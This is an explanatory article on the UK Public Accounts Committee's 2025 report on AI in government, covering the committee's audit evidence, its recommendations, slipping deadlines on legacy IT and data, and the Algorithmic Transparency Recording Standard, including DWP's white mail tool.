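# The UK Public Accounts Committee's 2025 report "Use of AI in Government"

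## The inquiry, the audit behind it and the two sides' cases

*Use of AI in Government* is a report by the Public Accounts Committee (PAC) on how UK ministries and public agencies were adopting artificial intelligence and what stood in their way. The PAC, a cross-party House of Commons committee that examines whether the government spends public money well, published it on 26 March 2025 after questioning senior civil servants that January. The MPs thought AI could make public services quicker and more efficient, but that old computer systems, poor data, a lack of openness and a shortage of skilled staff could prevent this. They doubted that the government's plans for fixing these problems were strong enough. The government accepted most of the committee's account of the problems, and had published much of it itself.

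### How the committee works

The PAC dates from Gladstone's time as chancellor. The policy researchers Elston and Zhang, in *Does government implement recommendations from the Public Accounts Committee?*, call it the oldest and reputedly the most influential committee of backbench MPs in the Commons. Much of that influence comes from the National Audit Office (NAO), the independent public spending watchdog, whose studies form the basis of the committee's work. The head of the NAO, the Comptroller and Auditor General, is an officer of the House of Commons. This official must by law "have regard to" the committee's proposals, according to *Committee of Public Accounts (Public Accounts Committee)* in Erskine May, the standard guide to parliamentary procedure.

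A typical inquiry starts when the NAO publishes a study of a programme. The committee then calls the permanent secretaries, the most senior civil servants in the departments concerned. They appear as "accounting officers", meaning that they, not their ministers, answer personally for the money. After the hearing, the MPs agree a report with numbered conclusions and recommendations. The government replies in a Treasury Minute, a formal paper in which it accepts or rejects each recommendation and sets a target date for those it accepts.

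From then on, the committee can only press departments to act. It has no power to make them spend money, replace a system or hire anyone. The Treasury publishes updates on what departments have done, and the committee will recall accounting officers whose performance does not satisfy it, as HM Treasury's *Treasury minutes progress report* explains. The prospect of a second hearing gives a permanent secretary a reason to deliver. In December 2010 the Commons passed a motion calling on the government to carry out every recommendation it had accepted, and on ministers to explain to the House any they had not carried out within a year, but the motion was not binding.

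### What the auditors found

The inquiry built on the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, published on 15 March 2024. The auditors asked how well prepared the government was to benefit from AI in public services and to limit the risks. They interviewed officials, read internal documents and carried out four light-touch case studies, one of them at the Department for Work and Pensions. The study also included a survey, which the committee later relied on more than any other part.

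In autumn 2023 the NAO sent a questionnaire to 89 government bodies, and 87 replied. The sample included 17 of the 24 ministerial departments, all 20 non-ministerial departments and 52 arm's-length bodies (agencies and other public organisations that work at some distance from ministers). Those 52 accounted for about 98% of arm's-length bodies' operating costs. The NAO asked each body what AI it was using, testing or planning, how it governed those uses and managed their risks, what obstacles it faced, and what help it wanted from the centre of government. The NAO counted only systems that learn a task from data. It excluded simple rule-based automation, AI built into ordinary software (such as spam filters) and civil servants' own occasional use of public chatbots.

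Thirty-two of the 87 bodies, or 37%, had at least one AI use fully running. They reported 74 uses in total, typically one or two each. Another 32 bodies had none running but were piloting or planning some, and the remaining 23 were doing neither. Politicians and officials most often repeat the figure that 70% of bodies were "piloting or planning" AI. That figure covers 61 bodies, 29 of which were already using AI, so the 37% and the 70% overlap heavily, although the PAC later contrasted them.

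Of the 32 bodies using AI, 21 used it to support operational decisions, such as which cases to look at first, and only six used it to serve or talk to the public directly. HM Land Registry, for example, had a tool that spots differences between application forms and other registration documents, and Natural England was predicting habitats across the country from satellite images and field records. Between 35 and 45 bodies were trying or planning generative AI, the kind that produces text, images or code, and 82% of those with trials or plans expected to have the first of them running within a year. Management lagged behind. Only 21% of the bodies surveyed had an AI strategy, though another 61% meant to write one, and 30% had risk and quality checks that explicitly covered AI.

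The National Audit Office's most influential finding, drawn from documents and interviews, was that the government's draft strategy for AI in the public sector named no department as the overall owner, did not explain the funding and had no performance measures yet. Three departments had begun drafting the strategy in 2023: the Treasury, the Cabinet Office and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which then handled AI policy for the wider economy. DSIT was to lead the work jointly with two Cabinet Office units, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO), which set digital policy across government, and the Incubator for AI (i.AI), a new team that builds AI tools for public bodies.

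A 2019 government review identified seven promising AI projects. CDDO told the auditors that no specific action or extra money had followed, though departments may have taken the projects forward themselves. The 2021 National AI Strategy promised that the public sector would set an example of safe and ethical use, but had no plan for delivering this, and the government disbanded the group overseeing delivery in March 2022. The NAO warned that value for money was at risk unless someone was made responsible for the new strategy.

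Nearly everyone replied to the survey, and the sample covered most of central government by size, so it gives a solid picture of what large central bodies believed they were doing in autumn 2023. It cannot show whether any of the 74 uses worked, saved money or treated people fairly, because the NAO did not check the answers independently. The count is also uncertain, because almost half of the bodies with AI running (15 of 32) kept no register of it, and whoever filled in the form may well have missed some uses. The NAO suggested that the chief digital and information officer fill it in, and digital chiefs have an obvious interest in telling auditors that old technology and scarce staff are holding them back. Their answers about barriers may still be right, but they are informed opinion rather than measurement. The survey also left out the smaller agencies, the NHS, local councils and schools.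 The committee was still relying on its figures in March 2025, although AI changes quickly and the survey was done only about a year after the release of ChatGPT.

### A new government and a new structure

The PAC first took up the NAO's findings in spring 2024. Its inquiry page gives 3 May as the deadline for written evidence and lists no hearing (Public Accounts Committee, *Use of artificial intelligence in government*, 2024). Labour won the general election in July, and the new Parliament's committee opened a second inquiry on 31 October 2024 (UK Parliament, *Use of AI in Government*, 2024).

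The Public Accounts Committee held its hearing on 30 January 2025. MPs put 58 questions to three witnesses, according to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2025). The witnesses were Sarah Munby, permanent secretary of DSIT since its creation in February 2023; Cat Little, permanent secretary of the Cabinet Office and chief operating officer of the civil service; and David Knott, the government's chief technology officer. The committee also received 37 written submissions from academics, technology suppliers, charities and others.

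Before the witnesses gave evidence, the government had already changed much of what the NAO had criticised. On 8 July 2024 it announced that three units would move from the Cabinet Office to DSIT: CDDO, i.AI and the Government Digital Service, which built GOV.UK and other shared digital products. Little told the committee that oversight had passed to DSIT on 1 September, that budgets would follow on 1 April 2025 and that line management would transfer on 1 June. In January 2025 DSIT merged the three units into one organisation, also called the Government Digital Service (GDS). The name therefore refers to a single delivery unit before the merger and to the whole digital centre of government afterwards. DSIT was recruiting a Government Chief Digital Officer, at second permanent secretary level, to run the merged organisation.

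DSIT also published two documents that January, and both sides have drawn on them. One was the *State of digital government review*. "Spoiler alert: it is not a good assessment," Munby told the MPs. The review described ageing systems, unfilled digital jobs, pay that could not compete with private firms, and purchasing habits that had not kept up with the technology market.

The companion paper, *A blueprint for modern digital government* (the Blueprint), set out the proposed reforms. Munby described six strands: joining up services, giving AI a much bigger place in digital strategy, building more shared infrastructure, improving leadership and talent, changing how the government funds and buys technology, and making organisations more open and accountable. One of the Blueprint's firmer commitments was that every public sector organisation would have a digital leader on its executive committee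 and a digital non-executive director on its board by 2026. DSIT left the detailed projects to a delivery plan, the Digital and AI Roadmap, which it expected to publish later in 2025.

### The committee's case

At its strongest, the committee's argument is that AI in government needs good data, skilled staff and public trust, all of which take years to build. AI tools learn from data, and much of the government's data is poor and sits in "legacy" systems, which are out of support or too old to update. Buying better AI does not fix this, supply staff who can tell a good tool from a bad one, or persuade people to trust software that plays a part in decisions about them. The government had already tried to build most of these foundations. The Public Accounts Committee had published critical reports on digital change in 2021 and 2023. An earlier roadmap, for 2022 to 2025, had prioritised the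 worst legacy systems, but it was nearing its end and some of them still lacked funding. Given this record, the government had to show results before another set of plans could be believed.

The witnesses did little to weaken this. Munby agreed that the government could not simply add AI to what it already had, and Knott conceded that the last effort to deal with legacy systems had identified the problem without solving it. Party politics doesn't explain the committee's doubts very well. The chair, Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, was a Conservative, but nine of the 16 members belonged to the governing Labour Party, and the minutes record no vote against any paragraph. The MPs wanted the government to use more AI, and one of their complaints was that so few trials had become working services.

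They drew six conclusions:

1. Old technology, poor data and weak data-sharing put the adoption of AI across the public sector at risk.
2. Slow progress on transparency and on firm standards is endangering public trust.
3. The public sector has been short of digital skills for years, and DSIT's plans may not close the gap.
4. DSIT has no systematic way to collect the lessons of AI pilots, and few tools have succeeded at scale.
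5. DSIT and the Cabinet Office have a long way to go before digital purchasing gives value for money and supports a healthy market of suppliers.
6. The public sector will see the benefits of AI only under strong leadership from DSIT, which may lack the leverage to change how other departments behave.

### The government's case

The government did not dispute the record, and its best answer was that the conditions behind the earlier failures had changed. The NAO's central complaint was about ownership, and ministers had acted on it before the committee opened its second inquiry by bringing policy, delivery and tool-building into one department under one head. Munby told the MPs that this had "pretty comprehensively addressed" the confusion over who was accountable. The committee's report attributes that view to the Cabinet Office, but the transcript attributes it to Munby, who ran the department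 that had gained the units. She added that having "one throat to choke" was a real benefit when AI was changing so fast and there were so few experts.

She also attributed past failures to governments that, over a very long period, had never given digital reform enough priority or political cover. Without that backing, she said, officials cannot co-ordinate departments that answer to different ministers. The Prime Minister had now made digital reform a priority, and a new group of ministers was steering it, chaired by the Chancellor of the Duchy of Lancaster, a senior Cabinet Office minister. Political backing is a remedy if the earlier programmes failed for lack of it, but it helps much less if they failed because of pay, money and the independence of departments.

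The rest of the government's case concerned the order of the work. Munby argued that an AI strategy makes no sense separate from the wider work on data, staff, funding and purchasing, and that nobody could do everything everywhere at once. The government would therefore start with an honest diagnosis, then publish the Blueprint, and then use the 2025 spending review and the Roadmap to turn its intentions into funded projects. On this view, a slow start shows that officials have understood the problem. This is a fair reply, since the committee itself wrote that there were no quick fixes.

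The weak point in the Public Accounts Committee's position is that it judged the new remedies by the record of the old ones, because it had nothing else to judge them by. The merged GDS was barely two months old when the report came out, and the NAO's survey predated the merger by more than a year. The committee welcomed the reorganisation, acknowledged that it was early days, and said it would look for more evidence.

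### Thirteen agreements

The government replied formally in June 2025 in HM Treasury's *Treasury Minutes* (2025), command paper CP 1341. It agreed to all 13 of the committee's recommendations, counting lettered parts separately, with target dates from October 2025 to June 2026.

The government agreed to every recommendation, but this committed it to less than it might suggest. Six of the recommendations, those on old technology, data and public trust, had a six-month deadline of late September 2025. The earliest date the government offered for any of them was October, and for three it was January 2026. In two others, the committee asked the Cabinet Office only to "consider" something. The government also agreed to the recommendation on spreading successful AI tools across departments while it was still deciding the scope of its own proposal and securing the money for it.

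In TechMarketView's *Government AI response* (17 June 2025), the analyst Georgina O'Toole argued that the government's reply repeated an old pattern. She wrote that DSIT had accepted the criticisms, but its new programme for AI adoption looked to her like one more reorganisation after many, and its promises on procurement sounded like those of every such reform in the past decade. She also pointed to a conflict between aims, because the government wanted one civil servant in ten to work in a digital role by 2030 while it cut administration costs by 16% and spending on consultants by £700 million a year. Her point about money is harder to dismiss than her point about repetition, since a reform can look like its predecessors and still work.

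Elston and Zhang provide firmer evidence by studying what happens after the government accepts a recommendation. Departments accept nearly 90% of the PAC's recommendations, compared with about 40% of those from other departmental committees. At the PAC's rate, all 13 recommendations would be accepted about one time in four even if each decision were independent, so DSIT's full acceptance is weak evidence of how seriously it took this report. Elston and Zhang then followed 524 accepted recommendations from 2010–12 and found that departments had reported 93.7% of them as implemented by November 2020. But departments assess their own progress. The Department of Health, for instance, moved its target date for a recommendation on social care budgets three times, then reported it as complete without the appeal system it had promised. Among the 110 cases with usable dates, only about a third were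 finished within six months of the original target. Elston and Zhang lacked the resources to check what departments had delivered in each case, so they cannot say how common such overstatement is, and the recommendations they studied are more than a decade old. Still, their findings give good reason to check what departments do after they agree to a recommendation in a Treasury Minute.

By the summer of 2025, the two sides agreed on the problems and, on paper, on the remedies. They disagreed about whether a reorganised digital centre, which had ministers' backing but no authority over other departments, could fix the problems that earlier programmes had not.

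## Old computer systems and poor data

The committee put old technology and poor data first among its conclusions. These problems are the fullest test so far of whether the new digital centre could do what earlier programmes had not. By early December 2026, the centre had protected some of the money for repairs and found that AI could speed up the work. But it had apparently not published a way to measure what old systems cost, and it had declined to say which ones the government should tackle first.

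### How an old system obstructs AI

Software that predicts which benefit claims need a closer look has to learn from past claims, which may be stored in a system built decades ago for a single purpose. Staff often have to extract such data by hand and repeat the job whenever the extract goes out of date. In *Government services* (2025), a later Public Accounts Committee report on what services cost, MPs described departments doing this just to work out their own costs.

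Records from different sources may also not match. Clive Betts, a Labour member of the committee, complained at the January 2025 hearing that GPs' data did not relate to hospitals' data about the same patients. A person can often tell that two differently written entries describe the same patient, but software that learns from mismatched records may mistake differences in record-keeping for differences between people.

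A working tool still has to receive each new claim and send back a prediction. Modern programs do this through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of requests that one program can send to another. Where an old system has no API, staff may have to copy the data across by hand. Munby, then DSIT's permanent secretary, told the Public Accounts Committee that her teams wanted more government data to come with APIs. Connecting an old system to a new one is also risky, because suppliers stop fixing security flaws in products they no longer support. Knott, the chief technology officer, noted that the day before, the National Audit Office had named legacy systems as a main source of weakness in the government's cyber defences.

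Renting computing power from a cloud company removes ageing hardware but leaves the old software as it was. Knott said that over 60% of central government's systems had moved to the cloud. The move can also make departments dependent on their supplier. In a separate inquiry, the Cabinet Office told the Public Accounts Committee that many legacy systems ran on a very small number of cloud providers, and that leaving some of those providers would be very difficult until departments had fixed the systems. A department that can't easily switch has little bargaining power over price and, presumably, less choice of AI tools.

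Some uses of AI avoid most of these problems. Munby gave the example of a chat assistant to help people find their way around GOV.UK's 700,000 pages, but she thought such cases were exceptions.

### What the figures measure

DSIT estimated that 28% of central government's systems were legacy in 2024. Legacy systems include those that are unsupported, no longer justify their cost, or otherwise carry too much risk. The estimate covers all such systems, whether or not they hold data that an AI tool would need. In December 2025 the Public Accounts Committee said that legacy systems made up around a third of the government's technology estate but almost half of its cost.

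The figure of 21 out of 72 covers only the worst systems. Departments had used a risk framework to identify a few hundred problem systems, and rated 72 of them red, meaning that they were likely to fail and that failure would do serious harm. About 51 of these had repair plans when officials last counted, and the committee described the other 21 as lacking funding. That count may have been a year old, because 51 out of 72 is 71%, and the UK government had already reported in a 2024 summary of progress on its earlier roadmap that 70% of red-rated systems had fully funded plans. Knott also told the MPs that the number of red-rated systems had gone up as more of them aged into the category, so the number without funding may have been higher than 21.

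The third figure comes from the National Audit Office's survey of 87 bodies, 62% of which named access to good-quality data as a barrier to AI. This problem is separate from old technology, since a new system can hold bad data too. None of the three figures measures how many AI projects old systems or poor data stopped. The committee based its warning on the witnesses' accounts of how these problems hold AI back, and the government did not dispute those accounts.

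### Four requests about money and data

The committee asked DSIT to set out publicly, within six months, how it would deal with four matters. The government soon began to change its dates for them.

| Recommendation | Date set in June 2025 | Revised dates | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: prioritise and fund repairs to the riskiest systems | Winter 2025 | None | Government reported completion in October 2025 |
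| 1b: measure the cost of old systems and of inaction | January 2026 | June 2026, then autumn 2026 | No sign of a published method |
| 1c: track repair money and act on slow progress | January 2026 | May 2026, then autumn 2026 | Some funds ringfenced; no sign of completion |
| 1d: deal with poor data and barriers to sharing | October 2025 | None | Government reported completion in December 2025 |

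Recommendation 1a responded to officials' long-standing failure to track closely enough whether departments spent repair money on repairs. Knott admitted this failure and said that they often lacked the people to do the work. He also criticised the government for keeping systems for decades but funding them only for the few years of a project, so that they begin to decay when the project ends. GDS planned to test continuous funding with the Treasury.

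In its June 2025 reply, HM Treasury said that it and DSIT had assessed every bid in that year's spending review that dealt with old technology, and would use the results to decide which systems to fund first. GDS would then work through departments' business plans to keep funding on the riskiest systems. In a progress report that December, the government marked the recommendation as implemented in October. The entry describes the same steps and gives no figure for how many of the 21 systems had gained funding. DSIT also told the committee that departments had submitted fewer bids than it expected, so a shortage of Treasury money cannot fully explain the slow repairs.

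The UK government's *upgrading outdated legacy systems*, a page on its digital Roadmap website, describes several upgrades under way or planned. In September 2025 the Home Office began piloting a replacement for the Police National Computer. The environment department, Defra, planned to move 19 critical applications to the cloud and close two old data centres. The Department for Work and Pensions expected to finish rebuilding the software for Severe Disablement Allowance in December 2026. These projects are substantial, but they do not show how much of the problem remains.

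### How two deadlines slipped

Recommendations 1b and 1c were both originally due in January 2026. For 1b, GDS was to devise a consistent way to estimate the cost of running legacy systems and the cost of leaving them as they are. For 1c, it was to work with the Treasury on tracking the repair funding and checking that departments delivered the improvements promised in their bids.

On 18 November 2025 Emran Mian, by then DSIT's permanent secretary, wrote to the committee to move both dates. The trade news site PublicTechnology quoted his reasons. He moved 1b to June 2026 because the "scale and complexity of the work" meant officials needed longer to agree how to collect and analyse the data. He moved 1c to May so that it could join a wider programme with the Treasury to stop departments diverting money from cyber-security and legacy projects. GDS and the Treasury had already ringfenced funding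 for the main programmes and were working on measures of what the programmes achieved. The four-month delay was reasonable, since this work addressed the failure Knott had described.

The second delay is harder to excuse. Mian moved 1b to autumn in a letter of 18 May 2026, citing "the time required to put sufficient resource in place". The letter is quoted in *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026) on Beyond the Vote, a website that summarises parliamentary papers. Ten days later, the UK government reported in *understanding our digital systems*, another page on the Roadmap site, that the team responsible for the new approach to legacy technology had not been fully in place when the Roadmap came out in January 2026. 1b was first due that same month, so complexity was evidently not the only cause of the delay.

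Mian moved 1c to autumn as well. DSIT and the Treasury would now oversee the money under the Government Cyber Action Plan, launched in January 2026, and departments would report their results every six months.

The government appears to have missed the autumn date for 1b too. Mian had said that the cost measures would appear in a Technology Modernisation Action Plan. UK Parliament's *Government unable to say how much it spends on digital transformation* (2026) reports that on 22 October the government promised another Commons committee an action plan by the end of the year for setting up a taskforce on old systems. This may be the same plan, and there is no sign that either had come out by early December. There is also no public account of what the ringfenced money has achieved. The government also told that committee that its financial systems did not allow it to publish annual figures for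 digital spending. Without such figures, officials can still protect named programmes, but Parliament cannot easily judge whether departments spend enough on repairs overall.

By then DSIT no longer existed. In July 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, merged it with the Department for Business and Trade, leaving it unclear where GDS would sit, as Civil Service World reported in *Burnham merges DBT with DSIT and gives ‘digital’ back to DCMS* (2026). Elston and Zhang found that delays of this length are common, but this one matters because until GDS has a method for 1b, a department bidding for repair money will struggle to show what waiting would cost.

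### The dispute over a priority list

While these dates were changing, the committee asked DSIT for a list of known legacy systems and the services they supported. It made this request in *Government services*, published on 12 December 2025, and also asked DSIT to name, within six months, the systems to investigate first because their limitations might be wasting staff time and money.

DSIT supplied the list in February 2026 and asked the MPs to keep it confidential because it could help attackers choose targets. DSIT had rated systems from 1 to 6 on seven criteria, including lost expertise, expired contracts and known security flaws. Mian, quoted by Beyond the Vote, warned that the scores measured how bad a system's condition was, not how much depended on it. The data came from 2024, and DSIT had not updated it in 2025. Some government bodies had not taken part, and the list left out the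 Ministry of Defence's classified systems, the NHS and local councils.

DSIT would not commit to naming priorities within six months. Clifton-Brown, the committee's chair, objected in a letter of 27 April 2026, quoted by Beyond the Vote: "I would have thought that you already had sufficient information." He also pointed to the security risks of old systems and the limits they placed on AI. The same day, Baroness Lloyd answered a question in the House of Lords about how much legacy technology the government had fixed since January (*Government Departments*, 2026). She said DSIT had suspended its legacy reporting in 2025 because of the burden on departments, so it had no comprehensive account of what they had repaired or retired.

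Mian replied to Clifton-Brown on 21 May, arguing that the 2024 data was out of date and that a system's severity score "does not reliably indicate" where staff waste the most effort (quoted in Beyond the Vote, *Letter from the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology*, 2026). DSIT would instead ask departments for their own priorities through the Digital Business Review, a half-yearly check on their progress that Mian (2026) described in a later letter to the committee.

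He was right about the scores, since a very old system that runs without trouble may waste less staff time than a newer one that does its job badly. But the committee had asked only where to look first, and the old ratings could help with Clifton-Brown's worries about security and AI. Officials had already used such ratings to identify the 72 most dangerous systems. The data was also out of date partly because DSIT had stopped collecting it. The committee's argument is stronger, though departments may well know about waste that a central ranking would miss.

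Mian reported that DSIT and Defra had used AI tools that update old code to complete nine months of work in four weeks. Defra's teams then continued without DSIT's help, and four more organisations started pilots. At the hearing in January 2025, Knott had expected AI coding assistants to speed up work by only 10% to 15%. Global Government Forum reported in *UK closes AI pilots amid ‘strategic changes’ to prioritise legacy tech overhaul* (2026) that by May 2026 DSIT had closed some of its other AI pilots to speed up the replacement of old systems, described as "our most urgent task".

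### Who should share data, and with whom

New software does not by itself correct bad records or give one department access to another's. The committee's written evidence on data sharing was mixed. Reform, a think tank, blamed risk aversion inside government. The SAS Institute, which sells data-analysis software and could gain from more sharing, thought public bodies and private firms were missing a chance to innovate. Professor Suresh Renukappa and colleagues reported public concern about sensitive data reaching private firms that develop AI tools, and stressed that citizens should know how the government uses their data.

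Reform and Renukappa's group disagree less than they seem to, because departments could share far more data with each other without passing any to a company. The conflict between Renukappa's group and the SAS Institute is harder to resolve, and the committee did not try to resolve it.

Munby explained that a department that shares data carries the risk if something goes wrong, while the department that receives it gets the benefit, so refusing can be rational. She wanted officials to think more about the public's collective interest, while respecting the law and fairness. Her explanation of the caution is persuasive, but appealing to the common good still leaves the risk with the department that shares the data. As an example of the harm, Betts said that during the pandemic, public health directors could not get data from the Covid helplines that would have helped them raise vaccination rates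 in their communities.

DSIT officials had identified 191 datasets that other departments needed and listed 120 of them in a trial "data marketplace". DSIT also planned a National Data Library to make public data easier to find and reuse. The Data (Use and Access) Bill, which became law in June 2025, contained common standards for health and care data, though legal standards alone do not make existing records consistent. In December 2025 the government said that the library was backed by over £100 million and that more information would follow shortly. That same month, however, the Public Accounts Committee was still worried about "entrenched cultural barriers" and found that the government lacked common data standards.

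The government nevertheless marked recommendation 1d as implemented in December 2025, on the grounds that DSIT would set out its work on data sharing and data quality in the Roadmap. The Roadmap was not published until the following month, as the minister Ian Murray noted in *Government Departments* (2026). In *Rewiring the state* (2026), the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee said that the Roadmap needed overall measures of delivery. In June 2026 the National Audit Office warned that outdated systems and poor-quality data were still hampering financial management across government, according to Public Finance's *Legacy systems and data issues undermining financial management* (2026).

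The public concern that Renukappa and colleagues described is likely to grow as the library develops. The government wants it to serve businesses as well as researchers and officials, and people will want to know whether companies can see records about them.

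## Transparency and public trust

The government's main answer to the committee's concern about public trust is an online collection of records describing its algorithmic tools. The collection grew from 33 records at the time of the January 2025 hearing to 125 by April 2026. Outsiders cannot tell how complete it is, because the government does not appear to have published a count of the tools that need a record. There is little evidence so far that the records have increased public trust.

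### What a record contains

The Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form on which public bodies explain how and why they use an algorithmic tool. The government introduced it in November 2021 and publishes the completed forms on GOV.UK. According to Government Transformation's *Algorithmic transparency promotes public trust around AI*, each form has two tiers: a short explanation for the general public, and a longer account of the technology and its part in decisions. *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, links the ATRS to scandals such as the one in 2020, when an algorithm that estimated exam grades during the pandemic favoured pupils at private schools.

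A tool needs a record if it significantly influences decisions that affect the public or interacts directly with the public. A chatbot on a government website and software that selects benefit claims for checking would both need records, but a tool that only summarises officials' meetings probably would not. The standard covers algorithms in general, so some records may describe tools that don't use AI.

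The government made the standard mandatory for central departments on 6 February 2024 but did not publish the detailed rules on scope and exemptions until 17 December, six weeks before the hearing. Both dates appear in *Decision notice* (2025), the Information Commissioner's Office's ruling on a freedom of information dispute. "Relevant" arm's-length bodies must also comply, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*. The government only encourages the rest of the public sector to take part, according to its *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard guidance for public sector bodies*. The requirement is government policy and is not set out in an Act of Parliament.

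Departments can omit from a record anything they could withhold under freedom of information or data protection law, for instance to protect security or a supplier's commercial secrets. The team running the tool, the senior official responsible for it and the press office must all approve the record before it is published, and in high-profile cases a minister may have to as well. Each department writes the account of its own tools and has an interest in how those tools are perceived.

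### The white mail exchange

Luke Charters, a Labour member of the committee, raised the figure of 33 records with Munby and contrasted it with the hundreds of AI contracts across government. The comparison was rough, since many contracts may pay for tools that need no record, but Munby did not dispute his point. According to the committee's transcript, she told him, "We need to get more out," and expected about 20 more in February.

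Publication had only recently sped up. Computer Weekly reported that there were seven records in March 2024, when eight of the 32 bodies using AI told the National Audit Office that they always or usually complied with the standard. Ten new records came out two days before the hearing, according to PublicTechnology's *The previous government spent far too long concentrating on the doomsday scenarios* (2025).

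The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a "white mail" tool to read letters from benefit claimants, which can contain health information and other sensitive details. Charters then asked whether AI tools had access to these details. Munby said the head of DWP was the right person to answer. When he pressed her on whether DWP had been open enough about the tool, she replied twice that its record was on the way, which he took as a no. The blog post *DWP AI* notes that the public knew of the tool largely because freedom of information requests led to press reports.

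The day before the hearing, someone asked DWP for a list of the tools it planned to publish records on, any timetable for publishing those records, and any assessment of why it had not complied. DWP had no timetable or assessment. It withheld the list, saying it planned to publish the information later and needed time to check each record. In September 2025 the ICO ordered DWP to release the list within 30 days, noting that the request was for names, not finished records, and that some of the tools were already in use.

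### Inside the white mail record

The Department for Work and Pensions published a record for the tool on 27 November 2025, ten months after Munby told Charters it was coming. *Whitemail Insights and Vulnerability Scanner* defines white mail as, roughly, any post that is not one of the department's own forms. The system processes about 25,000 documents a day. It turns each scanned letter into text, including any handwriting, and removes personal details.

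A language model called BART, developed by Facebook, then checks for signs that the writer may be vulnerable. The system turns a label such as "financial hardship" into a statement, and the model estimates how likely the letter is to imply it. DWP uses eight of these labels, including suicide and domestic abuse. If the model finds a likely match, the letter's reference number goes on a daily list. Analysts check the list and pass cases to benefit staff, who can call up the original letter and decide whether to step in. The system sorts the remaining letters into nine subjects, such as a change of address.

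This answers much of Charters's question. The software does read letters about people's health, though DWP says it first removes anything that identifies them. DWP also says that the software does not affect anyone's entitlement to benefits, and that staff still handle the post as usual alongside it.

The record is much weaker on whether the tool works. Before launch, the developers, mostly from the consultancy Accenture, tested it on at least 15 invented documents per theme, some public examples and only two real letters. The model passed "without failure", and staff then checked its results daily and adjusted it. DWP gives no accuracy figures for real post. The worst mistake would be to miss a letter from someone at risk of suicide, and the record doesn't show how often that happens. DWP lists its impact assessments but not their findings, and reports that it identified "no key risk" at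 any stage. It also states that no protected characteristics remain in the text after redaction, which is hard to reconcile with the tool's search for mental health problems, since these can amount to a disability.

### How complete the collection is

In recommendation 2a, the committee asked DSIT to write to it within six months about departments' compliance with the standard and how DSIT planned to close the gaps and address public worries about privacy and the sharing of sensitive data. HM Treasury accepted the recommendation in June 2025, with a target date of January 2026. DSIT aimed to publish records by the end of 2025 for all in-scope tools that departments had identified by March 2025.

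The number of ATRS records rose quickly, reaching 59 in early May 2025 after 53 additions in a year, according to Data in Government's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025). Ten days after Mian's letter of 18 November, the minister Ian Murray gave Parliament a badly outdated figure of "over 36" (reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Public Sector*, 2025). In December HM Treasury put the total at over 90 and still listed 2a as open. The OECD article gives 125 for the following spring. The highest count is 136 records from 73 public bodies, in Tesseract Academy's undated *Algorithmic transparency corpus*.

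The government says it met its aim for the end of 2025. But the aim excluded arm's-length bodies, which run many of the services people use, as well as tools that departments had overlooked or started using after March. The number of overlooked tools could be large, given how many bodies had kept no register of their AI. The Government Digital Service (GDS) paper *Working in the open* nevertheless describes the result as "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. GDS did begin a campaign in July 2025 to help public bodies list their tools and write records.

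Without a separate count of tools in scope, nobody can work out what share of them has a record. Asked in a parliamentary question in early 2026 whether DSIT kept or planned a register of AI systems across government, Murray pointed to the ATRS itself. Outside groups have tried to supply the missing information. Counsel's *Good decision making* reports that by September 2025 the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had listed nine automated tools in the welfare system and rated six of them "low transparency". That list predates the white mail record, and the charity can include only the tools it has heard of.

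### Do records produce trust?

The Public Accounts Committee argues that the government cannot spread AI without public trust, that trust depends on openness, and that published records provide openness. It supports this argument with the auditors' survey, in which 67% of government bodies said central support in fostering public trust in AI was very important. That figure measures what officials think they need, not the public's own views.

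The Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the effects of data and AI on society, warned in its evidence that expanding AI without public confidence could cause a backlash or lead people to withdraw consent for the use of their data. Munby agreed that a lack of trust would eventually block progress. This argument is convincing where people have a choice, as patients do over some uses of their health records. Benefit claimants have much less choice. They can hardly stop DWP from reading their letters, so the government could adopt AI there without their trust. Anna Dixon, another Labour member, made the better argument for openness in their case when she said that people who lose a benefit cannot easily challenge the decision if they don't know how an algorithm contributed to it.

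The second step, that openness would raise trust, is less well supported. The Local Government Association, which represents councils, cited surveys showing low trust in how the government uses personal data, but low trust does not show that openness would raise it. The committee also drew on evidence from the Child Poverty Action Group to argue that public engagement and open reporting on AI build trust. Two cases involving DWP suggest that the effect depends on what people find out. Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm* describes how the campaign group learned that caseworkers received a random mix of high-risk and low-risk cases and appeared to make the decisions themselves. Foxglove was partly reassured, though it thought DWP should have published this before using the algorithm.

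In the other case, by contrast, DWP disclosed that an algorithm for checking advance payments of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, had correctly flagged about 2,300 claims a year that staff then rejected. That was less than 0.2% of the total, according to Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, and Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project said it raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. Publishing records is worthwhile because it helps people judge whether a tool deserves their trust, but it does not guarantee the government greater trust.

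The third step is the weakest, because few of the people affected are likely to read a record. According to the Open Government Partnership, an international body, research done before the government designed the form found that the public might not look for such information but liked it to exist so that specialists could examine it for them. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a study of public attitudes, found that people wanted more information about high-stakes uses and thought it more important to get it before or when they dealt with the algorithm.

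A page on GOV.UK does not meet that wish. The Public Law Project's proposal to an earlier inquiry by the committee would come closer: it argued that DWP should notify people when it used an automated tool to make a decision affecting them (Public Law Project's *Poor transparency in automated systems erodes public trust, Commons committee warns*). Munby told the MPs that, under government guidance, officials should say when AI has produced a letter or email. That helps the person who receives the letter, but not someone whose claim an algorithm has selected for checking.

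Specialists can still use the records on the public's behalf if departments include enough detail. The campaign group Big Brother Watch complained in *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* that officials had withheld the extent of bias in DWP's algorithms and even the programming languages used. Glitch, a charity that gave evidence to the inquiry, had wanted the committee to recommend audits, impact assessments and public oversight. In *UK public sector AI use requires accountability to protect fundamental rights*, it regretted that the MPs had asked only for better recording. The white mail record supports Glitch's case, since an independent audit could have supplied the missing error rates.

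In March 2026, GDS evaluated how well the records increase public understanding and trust. It describes the evaluation on the Roadmap site but does not give the results, so the findings from the most direct test of the committee's argument are still not public.

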